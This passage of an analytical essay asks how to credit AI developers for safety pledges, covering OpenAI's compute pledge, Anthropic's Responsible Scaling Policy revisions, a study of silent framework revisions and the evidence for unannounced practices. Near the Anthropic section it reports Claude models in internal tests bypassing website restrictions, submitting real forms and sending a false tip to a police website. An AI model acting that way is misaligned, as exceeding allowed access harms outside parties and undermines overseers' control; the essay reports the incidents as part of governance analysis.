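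| 5% every year for four years | 5 units | 40% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% in the fourth | 1 unit | 200% |

OpenAI does the same thing in every row, but the verdict ranges from a serious breach to delivering twice what the company owed. The real case is even harder to judge, because it is unclear what total the reported 1% to 2% is a share of.

OpenAI is right that its announcement mentioned other teams, but its claim that the compute was for AI safety in general is harder to defend. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and described safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as separate and already under way. If OpenAI counts that work towards the 20%, it has changed the promise.

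The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still, in theory, deliver most of the compute in the final months. To check whether it has kept the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much its research on aligning superintelligence had used since. There is good evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the support that the announcement led people to expect, but it is still unknown whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise. If it had pledged 5,000 chips to a named team by a certain date, anyone on that team could have said whether it kept the pledge.

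This dispute could not affect OpenAI's place at the top of Wang and colleagues' ranking, because the researchers excluded news reports. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research regardless of what Fortune published.

### Credit on signing day

The Seoul commitments earned their hosts and signatories much praise before anyone could check whether the companies had kept them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the signing, quotes 25 people, including three ministers and executives from many of the signatories. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the commitments "ensure" that leading companies will provide transparency and accountability, although at that point the companies had only agreed to a text.

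Some of the people quoted represented organisations that then failed to publish a safety framework. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. The chief executives of Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute also expressed support for safety. All three organisations were on METR's December 2025 list of signatories without a framework.

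An OpenAI vice president was also quoted praising the commitments as an important step. On the same day that governments credited OpenAI with this new promise, Fortune published Kahn's article, in which six people said the company had not kept its earlier 20% pledge.

Credit of this kind is seldom withdrawn, partly because a missed deadline gives people no event to report. When Mistral failed to publish a framework in February 2025, for example, there was no public event or press release. The ministers who had claimed credit also had little reason to follow up. Sunak's government left office in 2024, before the frameworks were due, and the Biden administration left in January 2025, weeks after the period that Wang and colleagues examined.

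Official records can make the problem worse. The UK Government's page on the Seoul commitments logs a single update, from 7 February 2025, which added new signatories. It does not record which signatories failed to deliver. In its list of key developments, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that industry commitments expanded in 2025 and that 12 companies published or updated frameworks that year. This is accurate, but the list omits how many companies had promised a framework, so a reader cannot tell from it that eight were missing.

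Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said in the signing-day press release that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitments. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. He was at least partly right. METR could identify the eight missing frameworks because the summit's hosts had obtained a promise that specified a document and a date. The hosts deserve some credit for that, even though many signatories failed to deliver.

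A funder or official can avoid much of the distortion by treating credit on signing day as provisional, writing down what each company has to produce and by when, and checking after the deadline. For the promise to publish a framework, that check would have required little more than visiting twenty companies' websites in February 2025.

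## What happens to credit when a promise is weakened later?

Checking a promise after its deadline works only if the promise hasn't changed, and several AI companies have repeatedly rewritten their safety frameworks. A funder who credited campaigners in 2023 with winning a strong commitment may discover in 2026 that the company has dropped it, or may never find out if the company's summary of its changes omits that one. Both problems arise with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework any developer published.

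### What Anthropic promised about pausing

In the first version of the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities required higher levels, with tighter security and more testing. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build more capable ones outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

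Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval. It expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its measures "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

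Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. As GovAI notes, the company could now lower its safeguards if a rival seemed about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), updated that March, still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

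### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It commits the company to delaying development and release in only two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it can't yet make a strong argument that its own is safe. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that theirs are safe and Anthropic's protections are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners on safety.

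Anthropic weakened other promises too. According to GovAI, it had committed to protecting the weights of more capable future models from state-level attackers, and now only recommends this to the whole industry. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on these goals but calls them "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model of the very capable kind described above and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

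Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, because nobody knew how to meet the matching security standard in time. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

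Karnofsky also thought that a pause would not persuade anyone else, because a company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

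The argument about pressure is more persuasive, and it should worry anyone who gives credit for strict promises. A threshold is useful only if staff report honestly when a model crosses it, and a severe penalty gives them a reason not to. The argument about competition explains the timing less well, since Anthropic had considered rivals' dangerous models in 2023 and decided that they were no excuse. Karnofsky himself wrote that the change was not a response to a recent discovery about the prospects for regulation.

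### Had people relied on a promise?

Critics of the change argue that Anthropic had let people rely on the pause commitment. Some said the company's employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. GovAI reports that Anthropic lost some trust because of the change, and that it had failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

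Karnofsky replied that he had always seen the original policy as a "v1" that the company would revise. He said he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits, because a company that cannot admit mistakes will keep bad rules. He accepts that it was easy to conclude that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

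Karnofsky is right that Anthropic never promised to leave the policy unchanged. But he also writes that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That describes the second version much better than the first, which allowed a large loosening only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic doesn't claim that such an emergency has occurred. The critics therefore have the better argument about what a reader in 2023 could reasonably expect, even if Karnofsky is right that the new policy will do more for safety.

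How much credit the original promise to pause deserved depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it. Writers at GovAI had thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why the promise's removal worried them less than it worried others. If they were right, the promise was never worth much and removing it did little harm. Someone who believes that Anthropic would have paused has to count the removal in February 2026 as a real loss. It would be inconsistent to credit the 2023 policy with a valuable promise and then treat dropping that promise as harmless.

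### How to count a silent revision

Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and defended the decision at length, so critics knew what to dispute. Many other changes go undisputed because hardly anyone notices them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) set out to measure how common silent revisions are. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

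Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 files in all, along with nine related documents. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave nineteen revisions. For each revision, Zhu collected whatever the developer had published to explain it, such as a list of changes, an announcement or a redline (a copy with every edit marked).

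Zhu traced every commitment in twelve of the nineteen revisions. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, from "we must" down to "we may". Zhu looked for each older commitment in the newer version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment appears only in another document or in a list of recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no counterpart in the older version as additions. This produced 710 entries.

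A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act or take part
- how strongly it binds the developer
- what the developer will disclose, and to whom
- what must follow from a given result

Rewording a commitment without changing its force does not count as a weakening. Meta altered a consequence when it changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind altered a threshold when it removed "e.g. 2x" from its definition of a substantial acceleration in AI progress, which left readers without a number to check. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some respects and weakened it in others.

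Finally, Zhu compared each material change with the developer's account. A change counted as announced if someone who read only the account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. A general statement was enough if it gave the direction and was specific enough to identify the commitment. A change was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or its group, but not how it had changed. It was silent if the account did not refer to it at all.

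Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, of which A are announced, P partly announced and S silent, so that M = A + P + S. Zhu defines two rates:

Strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient silent revision rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a vague mention as no mention, while the lenient rate includes any mention from which a reader would know where to look. The difference between them, P / M, is the share of changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely.

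### Anthropic's largest revision

Anthropic made 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0. It weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26.

| Status | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place |
| Partly announced | 31 | It stopped using a fourfold rise in effective computing power as a trigger for a full assessment. Its post gave the new reporting schedule but did not mention the old trigger |
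| Silent | 27 | It dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 0.31. In an account of more than 14,000 words, Anthropic mostly explained why it had loosened its commitments and described the changes in groups, so a reader could finish the account and still not know which individual promises had been removed.

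Anthropic had also softened its original pause promise before 2026. In the October 2024 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it could do so with faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu codes this change as a silent weakening. In its list of changes, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company could argue that equivalent interim measures kept the substance of the promise, but a reader of that list would not have learned that the pause rule had changed.

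### Which changes stayed silent

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the developer. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent by the strict standard and 118 (30%) by the lenient standard. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves these out of both rates because there was nothing to compare the changes with. This is reasonable, but it means the developer that explained least has no score. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

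The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments and mentions only one of the changes, the other two count as silent, although a reader might think the developer had disclosed the rewrite. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%.

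Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries of that revision fully announced only three. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken anything.

Most of the changes to existing commitments were for the worse. Across all twelve revisions, developers materially altered 306 commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%). Leaving out the changes that went in both directions lowers the share to 70%. These figures exclude the 173 new commitments that developers added, so they don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

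They were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation kept any one part of NASA from seeing the whole picture. On this account, staff who list changes record the ones they meant to make and overlook the rest. Zhu argues that such an oversight would leave many changes unreported but does not explain why bad news is left out more often than good. The second explanation, Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, does explain this, as does Brunsson's, because an organisation that depends on its public image will describe what it adds and say less about what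 it loosens. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and notes that the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Under the lenient standard, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so the gap almost disappears. Developers seem to have mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely. Much of the gap under the strict standard comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without DeepMind's two revisions, the strict rates of silence are about 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. For Anthropic's move to version 3.0, they are 77% and 75%, though the second figure is based on only four strengthenings. A small gap might arise simply because busy staff tend to remember what they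 added better than what they removed.

A silent revision also differs from the policy-practice decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which staff don't do what the policy says. In a silent revision, the policy doesn't match the company's description of it. A company that quietly deletes a test it never ran narrows the gap between its policy and its practice without making anyone safer.

### How far to trust the counts

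The study's most serious limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Zhu wrote the coding rules, and a Claude model applied them to all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to only one correction. The model then repeated the work three times without seeing the earlier results. For 249 entries, at least one run disagreed with the existing code. Zhu re-examined all 249, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

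These checks lowered one of the main results, the lenient rate, from 53% to 30%, largely because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote.

Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was at least 0.92 on whether and how a commitment had changed, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced". The strict rate for the sample would have been 52% or 55% under the models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's.

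Anthropic made all the models that did the coding, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. The models show no sign of having favoured the company, whose strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, but human coders would remove the doubt. The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has measured silent revision in, say, food safety standards, so 64% could be normal for documents of this kind.

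None of this affects the individual examples, which anyone can check because Zhu published both versions of the text for each change the paper discusses. There is good evidence that developers have made many material changes without clearly announcing them. The evidence is weaker on exactly how many, and weaker still on whether they do it more when the news is bad.

### Crediting a version for a period

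Giving someone credit for "Anthropic's pause commitment" is too vague because the company has had three different rules, each for a limited time.

| In force | What Anthropic promised about pausing |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2024 | To pause or delay whenever its safety procedures fell behind, with a large loosening only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but with interim measures allowed and a wider exception for competition |
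| From February 2026 | To delay if it had a clear lead and could not show that its model was safe, or if its protections fell short of those of uniformly careful competitors |

A promise that nobody has to invoke can still provide protection, as fire insurance does in a year without a fire, but only while it is in force. Suppose a reviewer in 2023 expected Anthropic's commitment to last ten years and credited its supporters on that basis. It lasted 29 months in some form, about a quarter of that time. The lost protection is probably more than three quarters of what the reviewer expected, because models are likely to be most dangerous in the later years. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so the company withdrew the promise before its most demanding part could apply.

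The people who worked for the 2023 text should keep credit for whatever it caused while it was in force, including any safeguards that outlasted it. They did not cause the weakening, and Karnofsky has publicly taken much of the responsibility for it. But they can no longer claim credit for a pause that Anthropic might have made in 2027. Anyone who wants credit for version 3.0 should wait to see whether the Risk Reports are candid and whether Anthropic meets the goals in its roadmap.

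Silent revisions can also make a company's follow-through look better than it was. Suppose a developer promises ten kinds of test, runs six, and then deletes the other four from its framework without mentioning it. A reviewer who reads only the current text will find six promises and six tests, and report that the company kept all its commitments. But the company kept only 60% of the commitments it originally got credit for. Zhu similarly argues that auditors who read only the latest version accept every silent change as the new baseline.

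Laws could make weakened promises easier to catch. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework, but a company can explain its reasons well without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

Even a version number may not identify a single text. Zhu found that developers had replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta posted an altered copy of version 1.1 of its framework that no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones already available, so two people could accurately cite version 1.1 and mean different commitments. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document from its website, so outsiders cannot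 check the company's published list of changes. Reviewers who give credit for a commitment should therefore save a dated copy of the text when they do so.

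## Can safety practices that nobody announced be credited?

Saving every version of a company's framework preserves only what the company chose to write down. An engineer might add a filter for dangerous biology questions that the company then runs for years without mentioning it. An unannounced practice like this can lower risk as much as one in a published policy, so the people who introduced it deserve as much credit. But it is hard to confirm that such a practice exists, because a company can invent or exaggerate one when there is credit to gain.

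### Why a company might do more than it says

Some safeguards work better in secret, since a developer that publishes how it spots insider threats tells dishonest employees what to avoid. Saying nothing is also legally safer than making a statement that may turn out to be false.

Competition is another reason to keep safety practices secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on conversations with current and former staff at AI companies, suggests that a company may not want rivals to copy a technique that makes its models more reliable, because customers will pay for reliability. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The essay cites interviews in the self-driving car industry, where people saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. A company might even hide a safeguard it invented but finds too expensive, so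 that nobody asks why it isn't using it. Inventing a safeguard without using it doesn't make the company's models any safer.

According to the same essay, most unpublished safety work probably has more ordinary explanations. A busy team may not have time to write a paper, and small engineering improvements rarely look like research.

### Practising without a policy

A company may also avoid writing a practice down so that it can stop later. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, looked for this among US police agencies that used community policing, in which officers work with residents on local problems. Residents can see community policing for themselves, whereas Meyer and Rowan's theory assumes that outsiders cannot see what an organisation does, which lets it adopt a policy and skip the practice. Desai proposed that some organisations respond to this visibility by carrying out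 the practice without adopting a formal policy, to keep expectations low and stay free to change or abandon the practice.

Agencies that used community policing more often were more likely to have formal policies on it. The link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures and needed more flexibility. Desai found no evidence that powerful outsiders could push agencies to adopt policies faster as the practices became more common.

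The first finding gives some support to crediting texts, because a policy was still a sign of practice. The second is a reason not to read too much into a missing policy, especially at an organisation that has to please several groups at once. AI developers have to please investors who want fast releases, governments that want caution and customers who dislike refusals. The comparison with police is limited, though, because anyone can see an officer walking a beat, while hardly anyone outside a developer can see its tests. The pattern is also only indirect evidence of motive, since some police chiefs may never have got round to writing a policy.

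If a company leaves a safeguard unwritten to stay free to drop it, that freedom should limit the credit it gets. Suppose a developer has staff review every suspicious biology request by hand for 18 months, then stops because the number of requests has doubled. It deserves credit for those 18 months. But a reviewer who learned of the practice in the first year and assumed it would continue would keep crediting it after it ended, because no written policy would have changed to show that it had stopped.

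### Utilities that understated their progress

Companies sometimes understate even the work they do report. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, called this "brownwashing" and measured it using a voluntary US Department of Energy register where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. The rules were loose, and companies could choose their own baselines. Kim and Lyon compared the cuts that 54 electric utilities reported between 1995 and 2003 with the actual changes in emissions, which they estimated from the fuel each utility burned. The fuel figures came mostly from filings to a federal regulator. A company officer and an independent accountant had to certify these filings, and false ones could bring significant penalties.

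For each utility and year, Kim and Lyon calculated

Gap = (R − A) / R

where R is the reported cut and A is the actual one. A utility that reported a cut of 100,000 tonnes but made one of 80,000 overstated its cut by 20% of the reported figure. If it had actually cut 130,000 tonnes, the gap would be −30%, an understatement.

The average gap was only 2.5%, and the most common values were close to zero. Many utilities overstated their cuts and many others understated them. Lyon said in University of Michigan News' *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely." Growing utilities tended to overstate, which Kim and Lyon attribute to their need for permits and regulators' goodwill. Utilities in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition tended to understate, particularly when profits were low. Investors had more influence there and might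 have seen green spending as a waste of their money.

Scrutiny made the reports more accurate. The effect of growth on exaggeration was about two thirds smaller in a state with an average number of members of the Sierra Club, a large US environmental group, than in a state with none. The evidence that scrutiny also reduced understatement was weaker. The researchers controlled for changes in total emissions, but part of the overall pattern may still arise because a shrinking utility emits less without trying and may not think to report that as an achievement. They could not study utilities that stayed out of the register and said nothing.

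An AI developer may similarly have reason to exaggerate its safety work when it wants a government contract, and to play it down when investors worry about slow launches. Nobody has shown that AI developers play down their safety work. Kim and Lyon could detect understatement only because the utilities had to file certified fuel records, and no comparable public record exists of the tests AI developers run.

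### What staff at OpenAI and DeepMind have described

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in the July 2025 post *Reflections on OpenAI* that many people there were developing safety systems. French-Owen said they focused more on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as a power-seeking AI. "Most of the work which is done *isn't published*," French-Owen wrote, adding that OpenAI should do more to release it.

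French-Owen's account is more credible than a press release because he had already left OpenAI and criticised the company as well as defending it. However, he had helped launch Codex, a coding product, and did not claim to have worked on safety. OpenAI had grown to more than 3,000 people and restricted who could see what, and he called his view of it "my little window". He also admired the company and thought he might return one day.

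Other insiders give different accounts. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Gao acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on publishing work that drew attention to existential risks. Gao and French-Owen could both be right, because Gao was describing research on extreme risks and French-Owen was describing mostly engineering against everyday ones.

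French-Owen names no unpublished safeguards, so his post can't justify credit for any particular one. Unpublished work may also include experiments that failed or tools that no product uses. A reviewer can reasonably take the post as a reason not to assume that OpenAI lacks a safeguard just because it hasn't described one.

The evidence about Google DeepMind concerns research papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting of publications. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) includes a passage from the report that mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also said the company had withheld work showing weaker performance by Google's models, according to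 Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Seven sources are better than one, but stricter rules on papers don't show that DeepMind has safeguards outsiders haven't heard of. If anything, the last detail suggests that an AI company's unpublished material may include bad news, and someone who could read all of it might lower the company's score.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

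In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic published its account shortly before it made Claude widely available, when a reputation for restraint could help attract customers.

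Anthropic published research on training a chatbot assistant in April 2022, so it clearly had the technology, and it did not release a public chatbot that year. Its reason for waiting is much harder to confirm than these facts. If Anthropic had lacked the staff or computing power to run a public chatbot in 2022, the decision to wait would have changed nothing and would deserve no credit. A statement from the following year cannot establish why Anthropic waited, though internal emails about a possible launch date could.

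The company disclosed another decision much sooner. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic announced the cut in October 2026 along with the incidents that prompted it, so the safeguard was hidden only briefly, if at all. But anyone who had assumed before then that Anthropic quietly kept its test models off real websites would have been wrong.

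One of those incidents also shows that a company may not know its own practice. Fortune reported in October that in July a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report it. If someone had asked Anthropic's managers in August whether their tests affected the outside world, they might honestly have given a false answer.

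Anthropic's claim about web access is at least specific enough to check, since a reviewer could search network records for any evaluation that reached a live website after the suspension began. The reviewer should also ask when access resumes, because a company can end a suspension without announcing it.

### How scoring documents can reverse a ranking

Outsiders usually have to compare companies by their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a scheme that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

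A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, though some of those companies may have internal auditors their frameworks don't mention. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that have strong practices but document little, and overrate those that make detailed commitments but follow through poorly. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, also based on public documents, have a similar weakness.

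A hypothetical pair of developers shows how much this could matter. The reviewer is looking for ten safeguards and gives one point for each.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in use | 8 | 4 |
| Safeguards in its framework | 3 | 7 |
| Score based on the framework | 30% | 70% |
| Score based on practice | 80% | 40% |

B has promised at least three safeguards that it doesn't use, and A uses at least five that it has never mentioned. The reviewer who reads only the frameworks ranks B far ahead.

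In an earlier round, SaferAI scored all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues dropped these partly because some companies publish far more than others, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, the company may still be doing it or may have stopped years ago. The researchers were unsure whether such a practice should count.

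The choice of documents also affects real rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta made more explicit commitments on some points, while DeepMind used wording that left it more discretion. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, covers a wider range of safety practices and gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that companies should document these practices publicly. They say a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair way to judge a framework, but it would be a mistake to use the scores to rank the companies by how safely they operate.

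### Would this only reward boasting?

If reviewers credit practices that nobody announced, companies may start claiming ones that never existed. A company that breaks a published promise can at least be embarrassed, but one that tells a story about its past caution risks almost nothing. Crediting unannounced practices also favours companies with good publicists.

The objection is strong because rewarding claims about unannounced practices can make those claims less informative. Suppose a developer says it has been testing whether its models could help with biological weapons since 2023, and a reviewer had thought this 50% likely. Suppose also that 90% of developers that did such tests would say so, as would 30% of those that didn't, perhaps because they count an informal check. The claim should then raise the reviewer's estimate to 75%. If credit becomes valuable enough that 60% of the developers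 that didn't test make the same claim, it should raise the estimate only to 60%.

Refusing all credit for hidden practices also encourages companies to spend money on publicity instead of protection. It is better to demand evidence that a company without the practice would struggle to produce. In the same example, suppose that 80% of the developers that tested could show an auditor detailed results dated 2023, but only 2% of the others could fake them. Seeing such results should raise the estimate from 50% to about 98%.

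Companies can be credited for unannounced safety practices without publishing the evidence. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes giving outside auditors, bound by confidentiality agreements, full access to developers' safety research. An auditor could confirm that a company has an effective system for detecting insider threats without revealing how it works. Audits may be expensive for small developers, so crediting only audited practices would favour large ones.

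Until there is evidence about a practice, a reviewer can record it as unknown instead of absent. If evidence shows that a company has adopted four of ten safeguards and lacks two, and the company has said nothing about the other four, its score lies between 40% and 80%. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it doesn't treat secrecy as neglect, and the company can raise its minimum score by submitting evidence of other safeguards.

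### Which evidence deserves the most weight?

The best evidence of an unannounced safety practice is dated records from the time, such as test results, the software change that added a filter, or minutes of a meeting that delayed a release. Staff usually create these records to do their jobs, before anyone knows which practices will later earn credit. The main danger is that the company holds the records and can choose which to show, so a complete log of tests is much better evidence than a few impressive examples.

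A company can also keep a document secret and prove later that it existed by a certain date. It uses a standard program to turn the document into a short code, and publishes only the code. When it eventually releases the document, anyone can run the same program and check that the codes match. Changing a single word would produce a different code. This proves that the document existed when the company published the code, but not that its contents were true. A company could publish codes for two contradictory documents and later release only the flattering one.

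An independent audit ranks just below the records, and only because its conclusions depend on them and reviewers can reach different findings, as New York City's regulator and the State Comptroller did when they checked the same companies. Auditors can choose which records to examine and can watch a safeguard working, which overcomes much of the selection problem. However, an audit in 2026 is weak evidence of what a company did in 2023 unless the auditor saw records from that year.

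Testimony under oath is valuable because a witness who lies may be prosecuted, and because opposing lawyers can ask about matters a company would rather avoid. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce such testimony. But a witness under oath can still misremember events or have seen only part of a company's work. French-Owen, for example, could swear to everything in his post without knowing what the biology team was doing.

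Several witnesses can be persuasive even if they are not under oath, provided they worked in different places and did not rely on one another. Fortune's six sources on OpenAI's Superalignment team agreed on the main point, but all six described the same team.

Contracts may also affect who speaks. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at DeepMind in London have complained of legally binding limits on what they can tell the public. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the disputed clauses as a lifelong ban on criticism. Google says it does not apply the restriction to people who have left and has changed the contracts of new employees, but researchers want it to change the older agreements too. A clause that forbids criticism still allows staff to praise their employer. If five employees under such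 a contract describe excellent hidden safeguards and nobody disagrees, the others' silence offers little reassurance. Courts can often require witnesses to testify despite a confidentiality agreement, which is another reason to give sworn testimony more weight.

A company's later statements are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, though precise ones that outsiders can check are worth more than vague ones. Later accounts do not always exaggerate a company's caution. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model for several months in 2019 because it feared misuse. In a 2025 post, it said this approach treated its systems with outsized caution relative to their apparent power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Fortune, 2025) and argued that the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence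 of immediate danger. OpenAI's 2019 announcements are better evidence of why it delayed the model than its 2025 post.

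## Did the texts change practice or describe it?

Dated records can prove that a company tested its models, but not that it did so because of a pledge. If nearly every signatory keeps a promise, the promise may have changed their behavior, or they may have promised what they were already doing. Political scientists have argued about this problem since the 1990s, mostly using treaties, because these have enough signatories and years of data to compare the two explanations.

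### Treaties that ask for little

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had found that governments generally kept their treaties, even though hardly anyone punished violators. They concluded that treaties needed clearer wording, technical help and more openness rather than stronger enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but not the conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

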